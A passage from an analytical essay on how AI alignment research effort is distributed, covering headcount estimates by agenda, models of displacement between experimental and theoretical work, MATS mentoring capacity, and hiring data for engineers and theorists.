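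Wentworth says that when he raises the hard problems, researchers rarely deny them but say their work could be one part of a larger solution. He replies that designing a part for a solution nobody has seen is difficult, and that few of them have seriously tried. A critic who largely agreed with him conceded that the field as it was in 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by working on easy ones, but expected this to take far too long. As in the dispute over Soares's serial chunks, much depends on how many years are left.

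Later reviewers of *The Field of AI Alignment* were still divided. One thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is people sensibly prioritizing problems they can make progress on, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Another found the description of flinching insightful, but argued that people with good research taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem.

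Other explanations for the shortage of theorists don't involve easy work. One participant in the discussion blamed MIRI's retreat from agent foundations, saying it led many people to assume that every similar approach was doomed. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* discusses Richard Ngo's view that the alignment community's own concepts failed to compete with those of machine learning in attracting recruits. If either explanation is right, cutting back experimental work would not move its researchers into theory.

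The clearest individual case is a physics doctoral student in field theory who wanted to help and was willing to be an underpaid assistant to someone with grand theoretical ambitions. The only way in that the student knew of was to apply to MATS, which "sounds like a great way to end up doing streetlight research". The student was hardly attracted by the easy work, but saw no way into any other kind.

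### How many people work on what

Arb Research estimates the size of many agendas in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full-time, or several people working part-time whose hours add up to the same amount.

| Agenda | Estimated FTEs in 2025 | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering of neural networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, including SAEs | 50–100 | 44 |
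| Extracting latent knowledge | 20–40 | 9 |
| Heuristic explanations (ARC's theory) | 1–10 | 5 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 6 |

The learning-theoretic agenda is Vanessa Kosoy's attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems. The review gives no estimate for agent foundations or debate.

The first two agendas, which are interpretability work, have 150 to 300 FTEs together, and the last three, which are theoretical, have 5 to 23. Interpretability could therefore be about 6 to 60 times as large as the three theoretical agendas combined. Wentworth partly exempts this kind of work from his criticism, though, so the comparison doesn't measure the problem he described.

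The learning-theoretic agenda has two listed outputs per FTE, while sparse coding has less than one, the reverse of what we would expect if theorists had nothing to show for their time. However, these figures don't measure productivity, because the lists are selections that mix papers with blog posts, and theorists who produced nothing may have left the field, as Alice did.

A separate 2025 count, made organization by organization, found about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety, twice its author's estimate for 2022. It covered 70 organizations and put each in a single category, so all 40 FTEs at Anthropic count as interpretability, although the company has several other safety teams. Its entries add up to 122 FTEs in interpretability groups, 8 in active agent foundations groups, and another 4 at ARC. The author found organizations partly with an AI search tool and estimated their staff from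 their websites. A researcher at an academic center listed with ten FTEs said the number was closer to eighteen and that the count had missed many Chinese groups.

The two sources also define the field differently. Arb Research guesses that over 500 FTEs at AI companies adjust models' behavior by training on their outputs, which is nearly the other source's total for all of technical AI safety. Much of this work is ordinary product development. If it counts as alignment research, theory's share of the field is much smaller still.

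### The bias toward legible work

According to *Methodology*, the review's account of its methods, the team collected preprints that mention "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from two online forums. A language model first filtered and sorted the results, and people then went through them by hand. The review includes about 700 of more than 2,000 links. *Methodology* doesn't explain how the team estimated FTEs.

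This method counts only people who publish, so it misses a theorist who spends a year on one definition and shares drafts only with colleagues. The theoretical agendas may therefore be larger than they look. But companies also keep many experiments private, and the team acknowledges that using only public information makes its numbers wrong by an unknown amount. The true ratio of experimenters to theorists could be higher or lower than the reported one.

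Some people appear under several agendas, so adding up the table's rows may count them more than once. The team also spent only about two hours on each entry. A reader found that one entry listed three papers under invented titles, which the team then replaced. Such an error wouldn't change an estimate of FTEs, but it is a reason not to read much into a difference between, say, 20 and 40.

Even perfect headcounts would not show whether one field draws researchers from another, because they record where people work, not where they would otherwise have gone. Suppose there are 200 interpretability researchers and 10 theorists. If none of the 200 could have contributed to theory, interpretability has drawn nobody from it. If 20 of them could and would have, theory has lost 20 of its 30 potential researchers. The headcounts are the same in both cases. Theory could also be small for other reasons,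 such as its shortage of money and mentors.

Tracking individuals would give better data. Fellowship programs could ask applicants what they would work on if every agenda had a place for them, then check what they were doing three years later. If many applicants wanted to do theory but ended up training probes, that would be evidence of displacement, especially if people with similar records who did get a place in theory went on to do well.

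### When displacement causes a net loss

The field is growing by around 20% a year, according to both Arb Research and the organization count. With the smaller total of 600, that is about 120 more people a year, so a group of 100 entrants is a realistic size to consider.

Suppose that a year of easily divided work is worth one unit, and that a year of theory by someone suited to it is worth $v$ units. Accessible projects do some good by bringing in people who would otherwise not have worked on alignment at all. Call their number $G$. They do harm by drawing in $D$ people who would otherwise have done theory successfully. Everyone else does the same work either way. Over a year the field gains $G$ units and loses $D(v-1)$, so it is worse off overall if

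$$v > 1 + \frac{G}{D}$$

The table gives this threshold for some invented cases.

| Would have done theory successfully ($D$) | Would not have worked on alignment ($G$) | Net loss if a year of theory is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 26 units |
| 5 | 50 | 11 units |
| 10 | 30 | 4 units |
| 10 | 0 | 1 unit |

If, without the easier work, two of the 100 entrants would have become theorists and fifty would have gone into other careers, the field loses only if a year of theory is worth more than 26 years of the easier work. If ten would have become theorists and thirty would have gone into other careers, the threshold falls to four years.

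Wentworth and his critics disagree mostly about $v$, so they could agree on every headcount and still reach opposite conclusions. Wentworth thinks much of the popular work is worth almost nothing, which makes $v$ enormous and any displacement a loss. Gao thinks some of it may turn out to solve important parts of the problem, which makes $v$ modest.

But Wentworth's own view of the recruits implies that $D$ is small. If typical newcomers lack the background to make progress on the core problems, few of the 100 would have become successful theorists, and the easier work displaces hardly anyone. His claims about who joins the field therefore weaken his complaint about what they work on. Most of the people theory has lost may be outside the field, like the physics student, or inside it with no one to train them. Fellowships like Altair's take only a few people at a time, so 100 eager theorists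 would not all have found places.

Still, a few researchers can matter a great deal to a small agenda. If five of the 100 entrants joined agent foundations instead of interpretability, the agent foundations workforce would grow from 8 to 13 in a year by the organization count, and interpretability would hardly be affected.

Nobody can reliably pick out those five in advance, so steering people toward theory also takes some who won't be good at it away from other work. Suppose a program persuades 20 of the 100 to try theory for a year, and five turn out to be good at it. The program gives up 20 units of other work and gains $5v$, so it is worthwhile if $v$ is more than 4. If only one of the 20 succeeds, $v$ has to be more than 20.

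If the 15 unsuccessful people returned to other work after three months, the loss would fall to 8.75 units and the threshold to 1.75. But Altair's fellows needed about three months to get up to speed, so a trial that short would mostly test how quickly people learn the background. It might also screen out someone who would have had a good idea in the second year.

### How scientists choose problems in other fields

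Nobody has measured $D$ or $v$ for alignment. Economists and sociologists have studied similar choices in biology and medicine, where they can compare millions of papers.

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, tested whether scientists favor safe research. They used millions of biomedical abstracts to build a network in which two chemicals are connected once a paper has linked them. A new paper can repeat a known connection, add one between familiar chemicals, or introduce a chemical new to the network. The riskier kinds of paper were rare. They were more likely to become highly influential, but not by enough to offset the greater risk of having nothing to publish. Evidence from prizewinners suggested that scientists occasionally take these risks in the hope of an extraordinary result.

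This is good evidence for the part of Wentworth's argument about selection. A career in biomedicine rewards Bob more reliably than Alice, even though her kind of project brings a larger reward when it works. The finding may well carry over to alignment, because alignment researchers also need publications to get jobs and grants. But a new connection between chemicals measures only novelty. An alignment project can be both novel and easy, like much of the 2025 work on emergent misalignment, and citations don't show whether a result made AI safer.

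In a related study the same year, Rzhetsky, Evans and two colleagues simulated thousands of other ways to explore such a network. They found that scientists' usual strategy suited individual careers that need steady output, but was inefficient for science as a whole in a mature field. Taking more risks and publishing failures would have sped up discovery. In alignment theory, ARC already publishes a version of such failures in its counterexamples, which save others from repeating an approach that cannot work.

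Structural biologists seem to do the reverse of streetlighting. They deposit the protein structures they solve in a public database, which includes objective measures of each structure's quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein estimated how important each structure was likely to seem before anyone had solved it. The structures with the most potential attracted the most competition, and teams finished them faster but with lower quality. This pattern was weaker among scientists whose positions put less pressure on them to publish first, which suggests that racing caused much of the drop in quality.

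Structural biologists can crowd into important problems because they largely agree on which proteins matter and have standard methods for studying them. Alignment researchers lack that agreement, so the study is weak evidence about whether they choose problems badly. It is more relevant to how researchers behave within a crowded agenda. Some SAE teams may have hurried to publish their designs, though slower teams could have relied on the same misleading score. A theorist in an agenda of five people has little reason to rush to publish first.

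Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much funding it takes to get scientists to change topics. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets aside money for research on a particular subject. Myers measured how close each subject was to scientists' earlier work and how the money on offer affected who applied. Moving a scientist even a small distance from their usual topic took a substantial amount of funding. But the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

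Established biomedical scientists have laboratories, staff and reputations tied to their subject, whereas a newcomer to alignment has invested very little. A newcomer's choice of first topic is therefore probably much easier to influence than the topic of someone ten years into a career. If so, easily divided work draws people from critical work mostly when they enter the field, and the effect becomes hard to undo. Alignment researchers seem to move between neighboring topics fairly easily, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team went from sparse autoencoders to practical problems within a year. But someone who has spent three years training probes would have much more to learn to work on natural latents.

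The same finding suggests that Wentworth's remedy would be costly, because moving physics postdocs into alignment is a large change of topic. UK AISI asks for a smaller change by offering complexity theorists a problem that already looks like complexity theory. Judging by Myers's results, that should cost less per person, but it works only for problems that somebody has already stated in the specialists' terms.

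### A mathematical problem divided among many people

Some theoretical work is open to many people, contrary to the discussion so far. An example from pure mathematics is the Equational Theories Project, which the well-known mathematician Terence Tao launched in September 2024 and invited anyone to join.

The project studied rules for combining two things into one, as addition combines two numbers. Write such an operation as $\diamond$. It may or may not obey a law such as

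$$x \diamond y = y \diamond x$$

which says that the order doesn't matter. The project took the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. For every ordered pair of different laws, it asked whether any operation that obeys the first must also obey the second. That makes $4{,}694 \times 4{,}693$ questions, or about 22 million.

Averaging two numbers obeys the law above, but with three numbers the result depends on how you group them. If you average 0 and 0, then average the result with 4, you get 2. If you average the second 0 with 4 first, then average the result with the first 0, you get 1. So the law about order doesn't imply the law about grouping.

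Results also combined well. If one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third without further work. One small table defining an operation can refute thousands of implications, because no law the operation satisfies implies any law it violates. Some participants searched for such tables by computer, others ran automated provers or worked out constructions by hand, and others built tools for viewing the results. Everyone wrote their proofs in Lean or used a program to translate them, so no expert had to check a stranger's contribution.

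Within about three weeks, fewer than a thousand questions were still open, but those took much longer. Participants had to invent new constructions for some of them, and they completed the last of the Lean proofs only in April 2025. Although the problem divided almost perfectly, a small remainder needed experienced mathematicians and months of thought.

The project shows that mathematics doesn't have to be done serially, and that a crowd can do reliable theoretical work if a computer checks it. A few problems in alignment theory have this form. Strangers improved the constant in the natural latents proof in the same way, and ARC's contest on random networks scores entries automatically. A machine learning engineer could work on problems like these for a month without giving up a career in experimental work, so displacement would be less of a concern.

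But Tao could write down all 22 million questions before anyone joined, while people in agent foundations are still arguing about which questions to ask. He also didn't need any particular answer, so the project could be a great success at 99% complete. An alignment theorist who settles 99% of the cases may still have left out the one in which a model deceives its overseers.

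## Interviews on mentoring: how many newcomers senior researchers can supervise

Volunteers in the Equational Theories Project needed little supervision because they could pick a question from a list and a computer checked their proofs. Most newcomers to alignment have no such list or automatic check, so they depend on an experienced researcher to help them choose a problem and tell them whether their results mean anything. Employers often say they hire few juniors because they are short of such researchers.

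### The interviews of late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. He concluded that a major bottleneck for technical organizations is the lack of senior people who can supervise others. Even when an organization has money, each senior researcher can guide only a limited number of juniors before the quality of the work falls.

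Organizations respond by hiring people who need very little supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set their own direction. They also try hard to avoid weak hires, who take up the time of the people they can least spare. So they prefer candidates they have worked with or whom a trusted colleague recommends. Ordinary academic references help them little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

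Teichman calls his report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. He doesn't say how many interviewees complained about supervision, or how many juniors are too many. MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field, and one person conducted and interpreted all the interviews. MATS also runs a training program and asked for donations in the same report, so it benefits if employers value its mentors' recommendations. But the finding doesn't entirely suit the interests of a program that mostly trains juniors, and it agrees with Altair's trouble keeping up with four fellows at Dovetail.

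### More fellows than jobs

A May 2026 review of the public evidence on hiring projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year. Many programs accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, and some took fewer fellows than they had room for. Some of these figures come from research the reviewer had not yet published, so outsiders can't check them.

Going by the 2025 count of organizations, technical AI safety adds about 120 researchers a year. At that rate, about 17 to 21 people would finish a fellowship for every researcher the field adds. The true ratio is probably lower, because some people complete several fellowships, some already work in the field, and the count missed some groups. But it would have to be much lower for every fellow who wanted a research job to find one.

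MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Other programs probably can't all match this rate. If three-quarters of 2,000 fellows found such work in one year, they would add 1,500 people to a field counted at 600.

A low acceptance rate doesn't show that most applicants were weak. Someone who applies to five programs, with a 3% chance at each, has about a 14% chance of getting at least one place if the decisions are independent. Programs that receive thousands of applications can spend only a little time on each, so they presumably reject many capable people largely by chance.

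### How many fellows a mentor takes

MATS appears to be the only large program that has published how many fellows and mentors it had in several cohorts. The figures below come from its *Summer 2022*, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*, and from a MATS retrospective on the winter of 2023–24.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
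| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

From 2022 to 2026, the number of MATS mentors nearly doubled each year, while the number of fellows grew by about 40% a year. MATS therefore grew by finding more mentors, not by giving each one more fellows. The 2026 ratio of fellows to mentors understates each mentor's load, because several mentors often share a project. In the winter of 2024–25, when MATS expected about 80 fellows, the median fellow had a mentor with three fellows.

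Fellows also stay longer than one cohort. MATS accepts about 80% of those who apply to continue for another six to twelve months, and it began running three cohorts a year in 2026. If a mentor took two fellows from every cohort and all of them stayed an extra six months, the mentor would supervise about four people at any time.

Applications to mentor make the shortage look less severe. For that same winter cohort, 87 prospective mentors applied to MATS and asked for a total of 223 fellows, nearly three times as many as it had places for. Meeting every request would have required 143 more places. At the rates MATS offers for winter 2027, $19,200 for each fellow's stipend and $24,000 for computing, those places would cost about $6.2 million, not counting housing, travel or staff. In this case, MATS's capacity was a tighter limit than the number of prospective mentors.

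Not everyone who wants to mentor does it well. MATS asked 12 advisors from across the field to rate applicants for mentor positions. It generally accepted those who averaged at least seven out of ten, and added some with lower scores to keep a range of research areas. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, reports that the program accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026.

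Taking a fellow is also a much smaller commitment than hiring someone. MATS pays the fellow and provides other support, and the mentor can let the arrangement end after ten to twelve weeks. A researcher who gives a fellow an hour a week may have no time to train a permanent colleague. The field could therefore have too few people to supervise newcomers in the years after a fellowship, even if it has enough mentors for short projects.

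### What a mentor supplies

Mentors usually start by helping newcomers choose a problem. A written list can provide much of this help, as Nanda's list of 200 problems did in interpretability. One large group of MATS mentors holds a session where dozens of researchers describe projects they want someone to do, and fellows then have about a week to try some out. Abram Demski, the theorist who lost his post at MIRI and now also mentors at MATS, instead discusses his current research with each fellow and tries to settle on a topic by the second week, so choosing a topic can take a fifth of a ten-week program.

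Once the work is under way, a mentor can catch mistakes before the fellow loses weeks to them. MATS employs research managers to take over some of this support. They meet most fellows weekly, help them plan and work through obstacles, and make sure mentors know what their fellows need. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, writes that fellows on average credit research management with an 18% increase in how much they get done. With about six fellows per manager, each manager would add roughly the output of one more fellow. Filan considers this plausible but not obvious, and he was writing partly to recruit managers.

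Making fellows more productive doesn't necessarily let a mentor take more of them. If each fellow needs two hours of supervision a week, a mentor with six hours available can take three. If a manager saves the mentor half an hour per fellow by handling planning and routine problems, the mentor can take four. But a manager with a general technical background may not notice that a fellow's experiment doesn't answer the research question. AI tools can find many errors in code and proofs, although Teichman's interviewees warned that junior engineers often accept bad AI-written code without questioning it.

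Someone who knows the agenda well also has to judge whether a finished result matters, except on the few problems that a computer can score.

A mentor's reference is probably the hardest part of mentoring to replace, because a list of research problems can't substitute for a mentor's judgment of a newcomer. Teichman's interviewees wanted mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would make references easier to compare, but mentors would still have to watch each fellow work. Even three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

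Some employers suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would sacrifice the research. Research managers see fellows every week, so they could also write references, but fellows would then trust them somewhat less. MATS separates support from evaluation so that fellows can get help with problems they would hide from a mentor who is judging them.

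### Agendas in which few people can judge the work

MATS mentors advertise somewhat different amounts of supervision time depending on the agenda. Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability, meets his fellows as a group for one hour a week, with extra meetings when they need them. Demski meets each fellow individually for an hour a week and holds a two-hour group meeting, so four fellows would take six hours a week. ARC promises each fellow at least an hour and often gives two or three. A stream that builds cybersecurity benchmarks offers an hour a week by default. Its mentors choose the project's direction and let the fellows decide how to carry it out.

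How much of the supervision someone else can do makes a bigger difference. Suppose a senior evaluation researcher has eight hours a week for supervision, and each newcomer needs two. If clear written standards let experienced colleagues provide an hour and a half of that, the senior researcher can oversee 16 newcomers, as long as those colleagues have 24 hours a week between them. A theorist with the same eight hours, who is the only person able to judge the work, can oversee four. Hiring more colleagues doesn't raise that number until one of them can judge the work too.

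The numbers are invented, but Inspect Evals worked much like the first case, because project managers and other volunteers reviewed each engineer's work. ARC was once closer to the second case, as its former researcher's trouble explaining the agenda suggests. It now matches each fellow with the most suitable of several mentors, and fellows typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. So a theory group can increase the number of newcomers it supervises, though it may first have to spend years training a second person to judge the research.

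Alignment evaluations rarely have such clear standards, so a team studying deception may not be able to supervise more newcomers than a theory group can.

MATS has published only rough figures by agenda. In the winter of 2024–25 it accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor, but those it accepted had more fellows each than the average mentor. This is consistent with interpretability having shared tools and many small projects. The higher number may also reflect a few unusually committed mentors, since Nanda alone has worked with about 60 fellows over the years.

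### A model of growth in mentors

A simple model shows how quickly a field could train its own mentors. Let $M_t$ be the number of mentors in year $t$. Each takes $f$ new fellows a year, a share $s$ of the fellows become mentors after $T$ years, and a share $d$ of mentors stop each year:

$$M_t = (1-d)\,M_{t-1} + s f\, M_{t-T}$$

The first term is the mentors who remain from last year, and the second is the former fellows who are now ready to mentor. Suppose each mentor takes three fellows a year, 10% of fellows become mentors after four years, and 10% of mentors stop each year. The number of mentors then eventually grows by about 12% a year. The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

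| Change | Growth in mentors per year |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Six fellows per mentor instead of three | 23% |
| 20% of fellows become mentors instead of 10% | 23% |
| Fellows become mentors after two years instead of four | 16% |
| 5% of mentors stop each year instead of 10% | 15% |

Starting with twice as many mentors would double their number in every later year, but it would not change the growth rate.

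The growth rate depends most on how many future mentors each mentor trains in a year, which is $f$ multiplied by $s$. Doubling the number of fellows per mentor doesn't help if each fellow then gets so little attention that the share who become mentors halves. That share is therefore the more promising number to raise. It also depends on what happens after the fellowship, because people usually need some years of research experience before they can supervise others. When a shortage of mentors leads employers to hire only people who need no training, the share falls and the shortage lasts longer.

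Nobody appears to have published the share of newcomers who become good mentors. Mentors in the winter 2023–24 cohort told MATS that 41% of the fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year, and that 16% could found an organization, but neither ability means that a fellow would mentor well. In the quickest cases, $T$ can be short. Nina Panickssery, for example, was a fellow in the summer of 2023, later joined Anthropic, and has since mentored in several cohorts, according to MATS.

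Training mentors from within the field is slow even when it works. If the share of fellows who become mentors doubled today, the change would add no mentors for four years. Recruiting established researchers from outside the field adds mentors immediately. If a field has 100 mentors and that number is growing by 12% a year, ten such recruits would raise that year's growth to 22%.

MATS must have found many of its own mentors this way. It had 527 alumni by mid-2026, many of whom had finished only recently. Even if a tenth had become MATS mentors, they would have filled only about half of that summer's 100 mentor positions.

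### Other reasons for hiring so few people

Teichman found one clear exception to the shortage of supervisors. Some larger, well-established organizations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount limits kept them from hiring. More mentors would not help there. He doesn't say how many organizations this applied to. If they include the big AI companies, which employ many of the field's senior researchers, the effect on newcomers could be considerable.

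Caution about hiring is harder to tell apart from a lack of supervisors, because a manager who fears a bad hire may well say they have no time to manage anyone. Kidd also argues that funders have held back the growth of young organizations, sometimes deliberately. By his figures, applications to mentor at MATS grow 50% a year, while the number of people doing AI safety research grows 25%. At those rates, would-be mentors would increase fivefold over four years and researchers 2.4-fold.

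Kidd concludes that the main constraints are training programs and people willing to found organizations. He helps run a training program and acknowledges the conflict of interest. In an older comment, he put more weight on mentors, writing that they are scarce and that a new researcher takes a long time to train and often needs an apprenticeship with one.

Funders may have good reasons to be cautious. In the discussion of Kidd's essay, one critic said that the typical MATS fellow had become weaker over several cohorts, and that half of them could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd replied that the claim about half the fellows was wrong, and that mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved. He thought the critic was instead seeing a shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and agendas. Another commenter complained that MATS had removed nearly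 all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. That seems exaggerated, since Demski and ARC both took fellows in 2026.

If Kidd is right about the shift, MATS has added supervision mostly in the agendas that were already easiest to divide. Higher average ratings can't show whether the fellows have also improved, because the newer mentors may want different skills. The critic asked for individual mentors' ratings over time. Rising ratings from people who have mentored since the early cohorts would be much better evidence of improvement, although few of them work on theory.

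## Hiring evidence: the supply of engineers and of theorists

Kidd says MATS has shifted from theoretical to empirical research. If so, it may be because empirical researchers are easier to find, or because employers and funders asked for them. Across the field, interpretability and evaluations may likewise be large because many people already have the skills for them, or because the organizations with money chose those agendas and recruited for them.

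### Who employers wanted in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organizations and funders. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (yams, Jones et al.) draws on these interviews and divides researchers into three types. Connectors link theory to experiments and start new agendas, as Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris have done. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually on an existing agenda, and use each result to choose the next. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators.

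| Employer or funder | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organizations with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organizations with 10–30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

AI companies had a long backlog of experiments and wanted people who could work through it. Most small organizations had formed around one Connector's ideas, so they had little use for a second Connector. Universities valued Connectors more than the other employers did, but they too mostly wanted Iterators. Funders of independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas.

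Connectors are also the hardest type to train. An employer can hire an Iterator from outside the field, although the new hire may need six months or more to retrain. Hiring a Connector this way is nearly impossible, according to yams and colleagues, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by doing it for a long time, in conversation with experts who have little time. Connectors are hard to recognize too. Employers can learn a lot about an Iterator from a coding test or a list of papers, but most interviewees thought that identifying a good Connector took several experts and weeks of conversation.

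Few employers wanted Connectors, but many aspiring ones were applying to MATS. MATS therefore concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced Connectors, and decided to favor Iterators when selecting applicants.

Connectors aren't the same as theorists, since most can design and run experiments and their ideas often concern current AI systems. The MATS team believed there were few openings of any kind for theoretical work that isn't about such systems. Someone who wants to do agent foundations therefore faces a smaller job market than the ranking of Connectors suggests.

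In the discussion of the study, one of its authors added that many interviewees had said they wanted something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The author thought each agenda could probably absorb over a hundred Iterators if it had enough managers and money. This shows that employers, like SAE researchers, had many experiments waiting, but not how much those experiments would help solve the problem each agenda addresses.

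### What had changed by late 2025

In Teichman's interviews for MATS, employers still preferred Iterators. But a majority of the technical organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the daily experimental work. In 2024, interviewees had not consistently predicted a shift in any direction.

The organizations also expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were starting to have AI agents build entire features. Senior engineers benefited more from these tools than junior ones. Teichman later said that AI companies now wanted people closer to a mix of Iterator and Connector, or at least Iterators with exceptional research taste.

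An engineer who spends six months retraining to run other people's experiments is therefore taking a bigger risk than in 2024. Whether Connectors will get more jobs is less clear. If AI agents run the experiments, one Connector can direct many more experiments, and a small organization may still not need a second Connector. The employers were also forecasting their own needs, and Teichman said MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up.

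MATS suggests that training people to set research agendas may help the field more than training people to work on existing ones, even though employers currently ask for the second group.

Some engineering jobs are also hard for newcomers to get. AI companies separate safety research from building safety measures into products. The product work must reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and companies fill these jobs largely with engineers they already employ.

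### How many engineers there are

Official US statistics have no category for machine learning engineers. The nearest categories in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) are much larger than the one for mathematicians.

| Occupation | US jobs, May 2025 | Average annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,687,890 | $148,100 |
| Data scientists | 262,440 | $126,800 |
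| Computer and information research scientists | 37,200 | $153,930 |
| Mathematicians | 2,030 | $129,260 |

Most software developers could not do machine learning research without a lot more training, so the first row greatly overstates the supply. The third row mixes machine learning researchers with theoretical computer scientists. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the occupation in that row will grow by 20% between 2024 and 2034, with about 3,200 openings a year.

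AI companies pay far more than these averages. *AI safety trust and integrity roles proliferate as a standalone career track* (Bennett, 2026) reports that machine learning engineers on an OpenAI team that prevents misuse earn $266,000 to $555,000, plus equity. Even the bottom of that range is about 1.8 times the average for software developers. These figures come from a job-board company's blog and cover one team that doesn't do alignment research, so they are only a rough guide to the salaries alignment organizations have to compete with.

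The careers organization 80,000 Hours runs a job board that covers AI safety more directly. Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analyzes three years of the board's listings, up to March 2026. The board tagged 43% of them as requiring research skills, 21% software engineering and 19% information security. It has no tag for theory, mathematics or philosophy, so a job for a theorist would count as research.

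Demand for engineering varies between employers. At AI companies, 46% of the research listings were also tagged for software engineering, compared with 38% at the UK AI Security Institute, 21% at non-profits and 12% at universities. The remaining listings were not all theoretical, since many research jobs concern law or policy. The board omits jobs that organizations fill without advertising.

### How many theorists there are

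The official count of 2,030 mathematicians excludes most university mathematicians, who are classified as teachers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mathematicians and Statisticians* lists 34,600 jobs for the two occupations combined in 2024, with median pay of $104,350, but statisticians hold most of those jobs.

New doctorates give a better idea of how many theorists might be available. Figures from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics show where new PhDs with jobs lined up were going. The academic jobs in this table exclude postdocs.

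| Field | Year | With a job lined up | Going to academic jobs | Going elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and statistics | 2004 | 350 | 256 | 94 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 2024 | 675 | 260 | 415 |
| Computer science | 2004 | 391 | 206 | 185 |
| Computer science | 2024 | 1,372 | 378 | 994 |

The number of new mathematicians and statisticians taking academic jobs hardly changed in twenty years, while the number taking other jobs more than quadrupled. These figures cover only accepted jobs, so they don't show how many academic posts were open. But they suggest that several hundred a year already leave for work outside universities.

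Philosophers are a smaller group. US universities awarded at least 612 doctorates in philosophy and religious studies in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by trend major field of doctorate and citizenship status*. The same count was 773 in 2014. Both counts combine philosophers with scholars of religion, and only some philosophers work on logic, decision theory or other subjects close to alignment.

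These numbers are small compared with the 1.7 million software developers, but large compared with the number of people working on alignment theory. The three theoretical agendas whose size Arb Research estimated had at most 23 FTEs in total. If one in forty of the 415 people in the 2024 row had joined them, they would have gained ten researchers in a year. So a national shortage of people with mathematical training can't be what keeps these agendas small, but they could still be small because too few of those people also understand alignment and have good judgment about what to prove. Even the technically trained people whom Wentworth would recruit would have to learn the problem.

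Low pay may deter many mathematicians. Dovetail paid its first fellows $25 an hour, which comes to $52,000 for a full-time year, or about 40% of the average for mathematicians. That was a trainee's wage at one small program, but a mathematician who took it also had no obvious job to move on to.

### Two explanations for the same mix

One explanation for the size of experimental agendas is that engineers are plentiful. If one in 10,000 American software developers became interested in alignment, that would be about 170 people. The same rate among the 2,030 mathematicians would produce nobody. Organizations would then take on the projects their applicants could do, even if they initially had no preference for experimental agendas.

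Recruitment through universities probably adds to this effect. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) notes that people who run AI safety groups at universities usually study computer science or something related. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that employers had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Neither engineers nor theorists are on that list. We would expect engineers to be absent if they were easy to find, but theorists would be on it if employers had been trying and failing to hire them.

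The other explanation is that employers and funders choose the agendas first and then recruit people to work on them. A few funders could have a large effect. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that one of them, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), probably provides well over half of philanthropic spending on AI safety.

In an interview with Haimes, Ryan Kidd described how such influence might work. MATS tried early on to understand how this funder made its decisions, and built its mentor selection committee around the experts the funder consulted. Haimes worried that MATS was choosing mentors to suit its funding. Kidd disagreed, saying that the funder had trusted MATS's process for at least two and a half years without being asked about particular mentors, and that MATS deliberately made room for some less popular agendas. Even so, a program that relies on the same experts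 as its main funder is likely to share many of the funder's judgments.

Kidd also told Haimes that research group leaders say they "do not need more ideas right now" and want people to carry out the ones they have. He recalled asking Shlegeris how to produce more researchers like him. Shlegeris suggested textbooks on game theory, along with evolutionary biology, history and psychology, but Kidd noted that Shlegeris's own group of MATS fellows mostly trains Iterators. Employers who were once newcomers with unusual ideas may now prefer to hire people who will work on those ideas.

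This preference may be sensible. Kidd asks people who want radically new ideas how they would recognize a good one. A funder that can't tell good theory from bad may do better paying for experiments whose results it can check. If so, the explanation based on employers' choices would be correct, and employers might also be choosing well.

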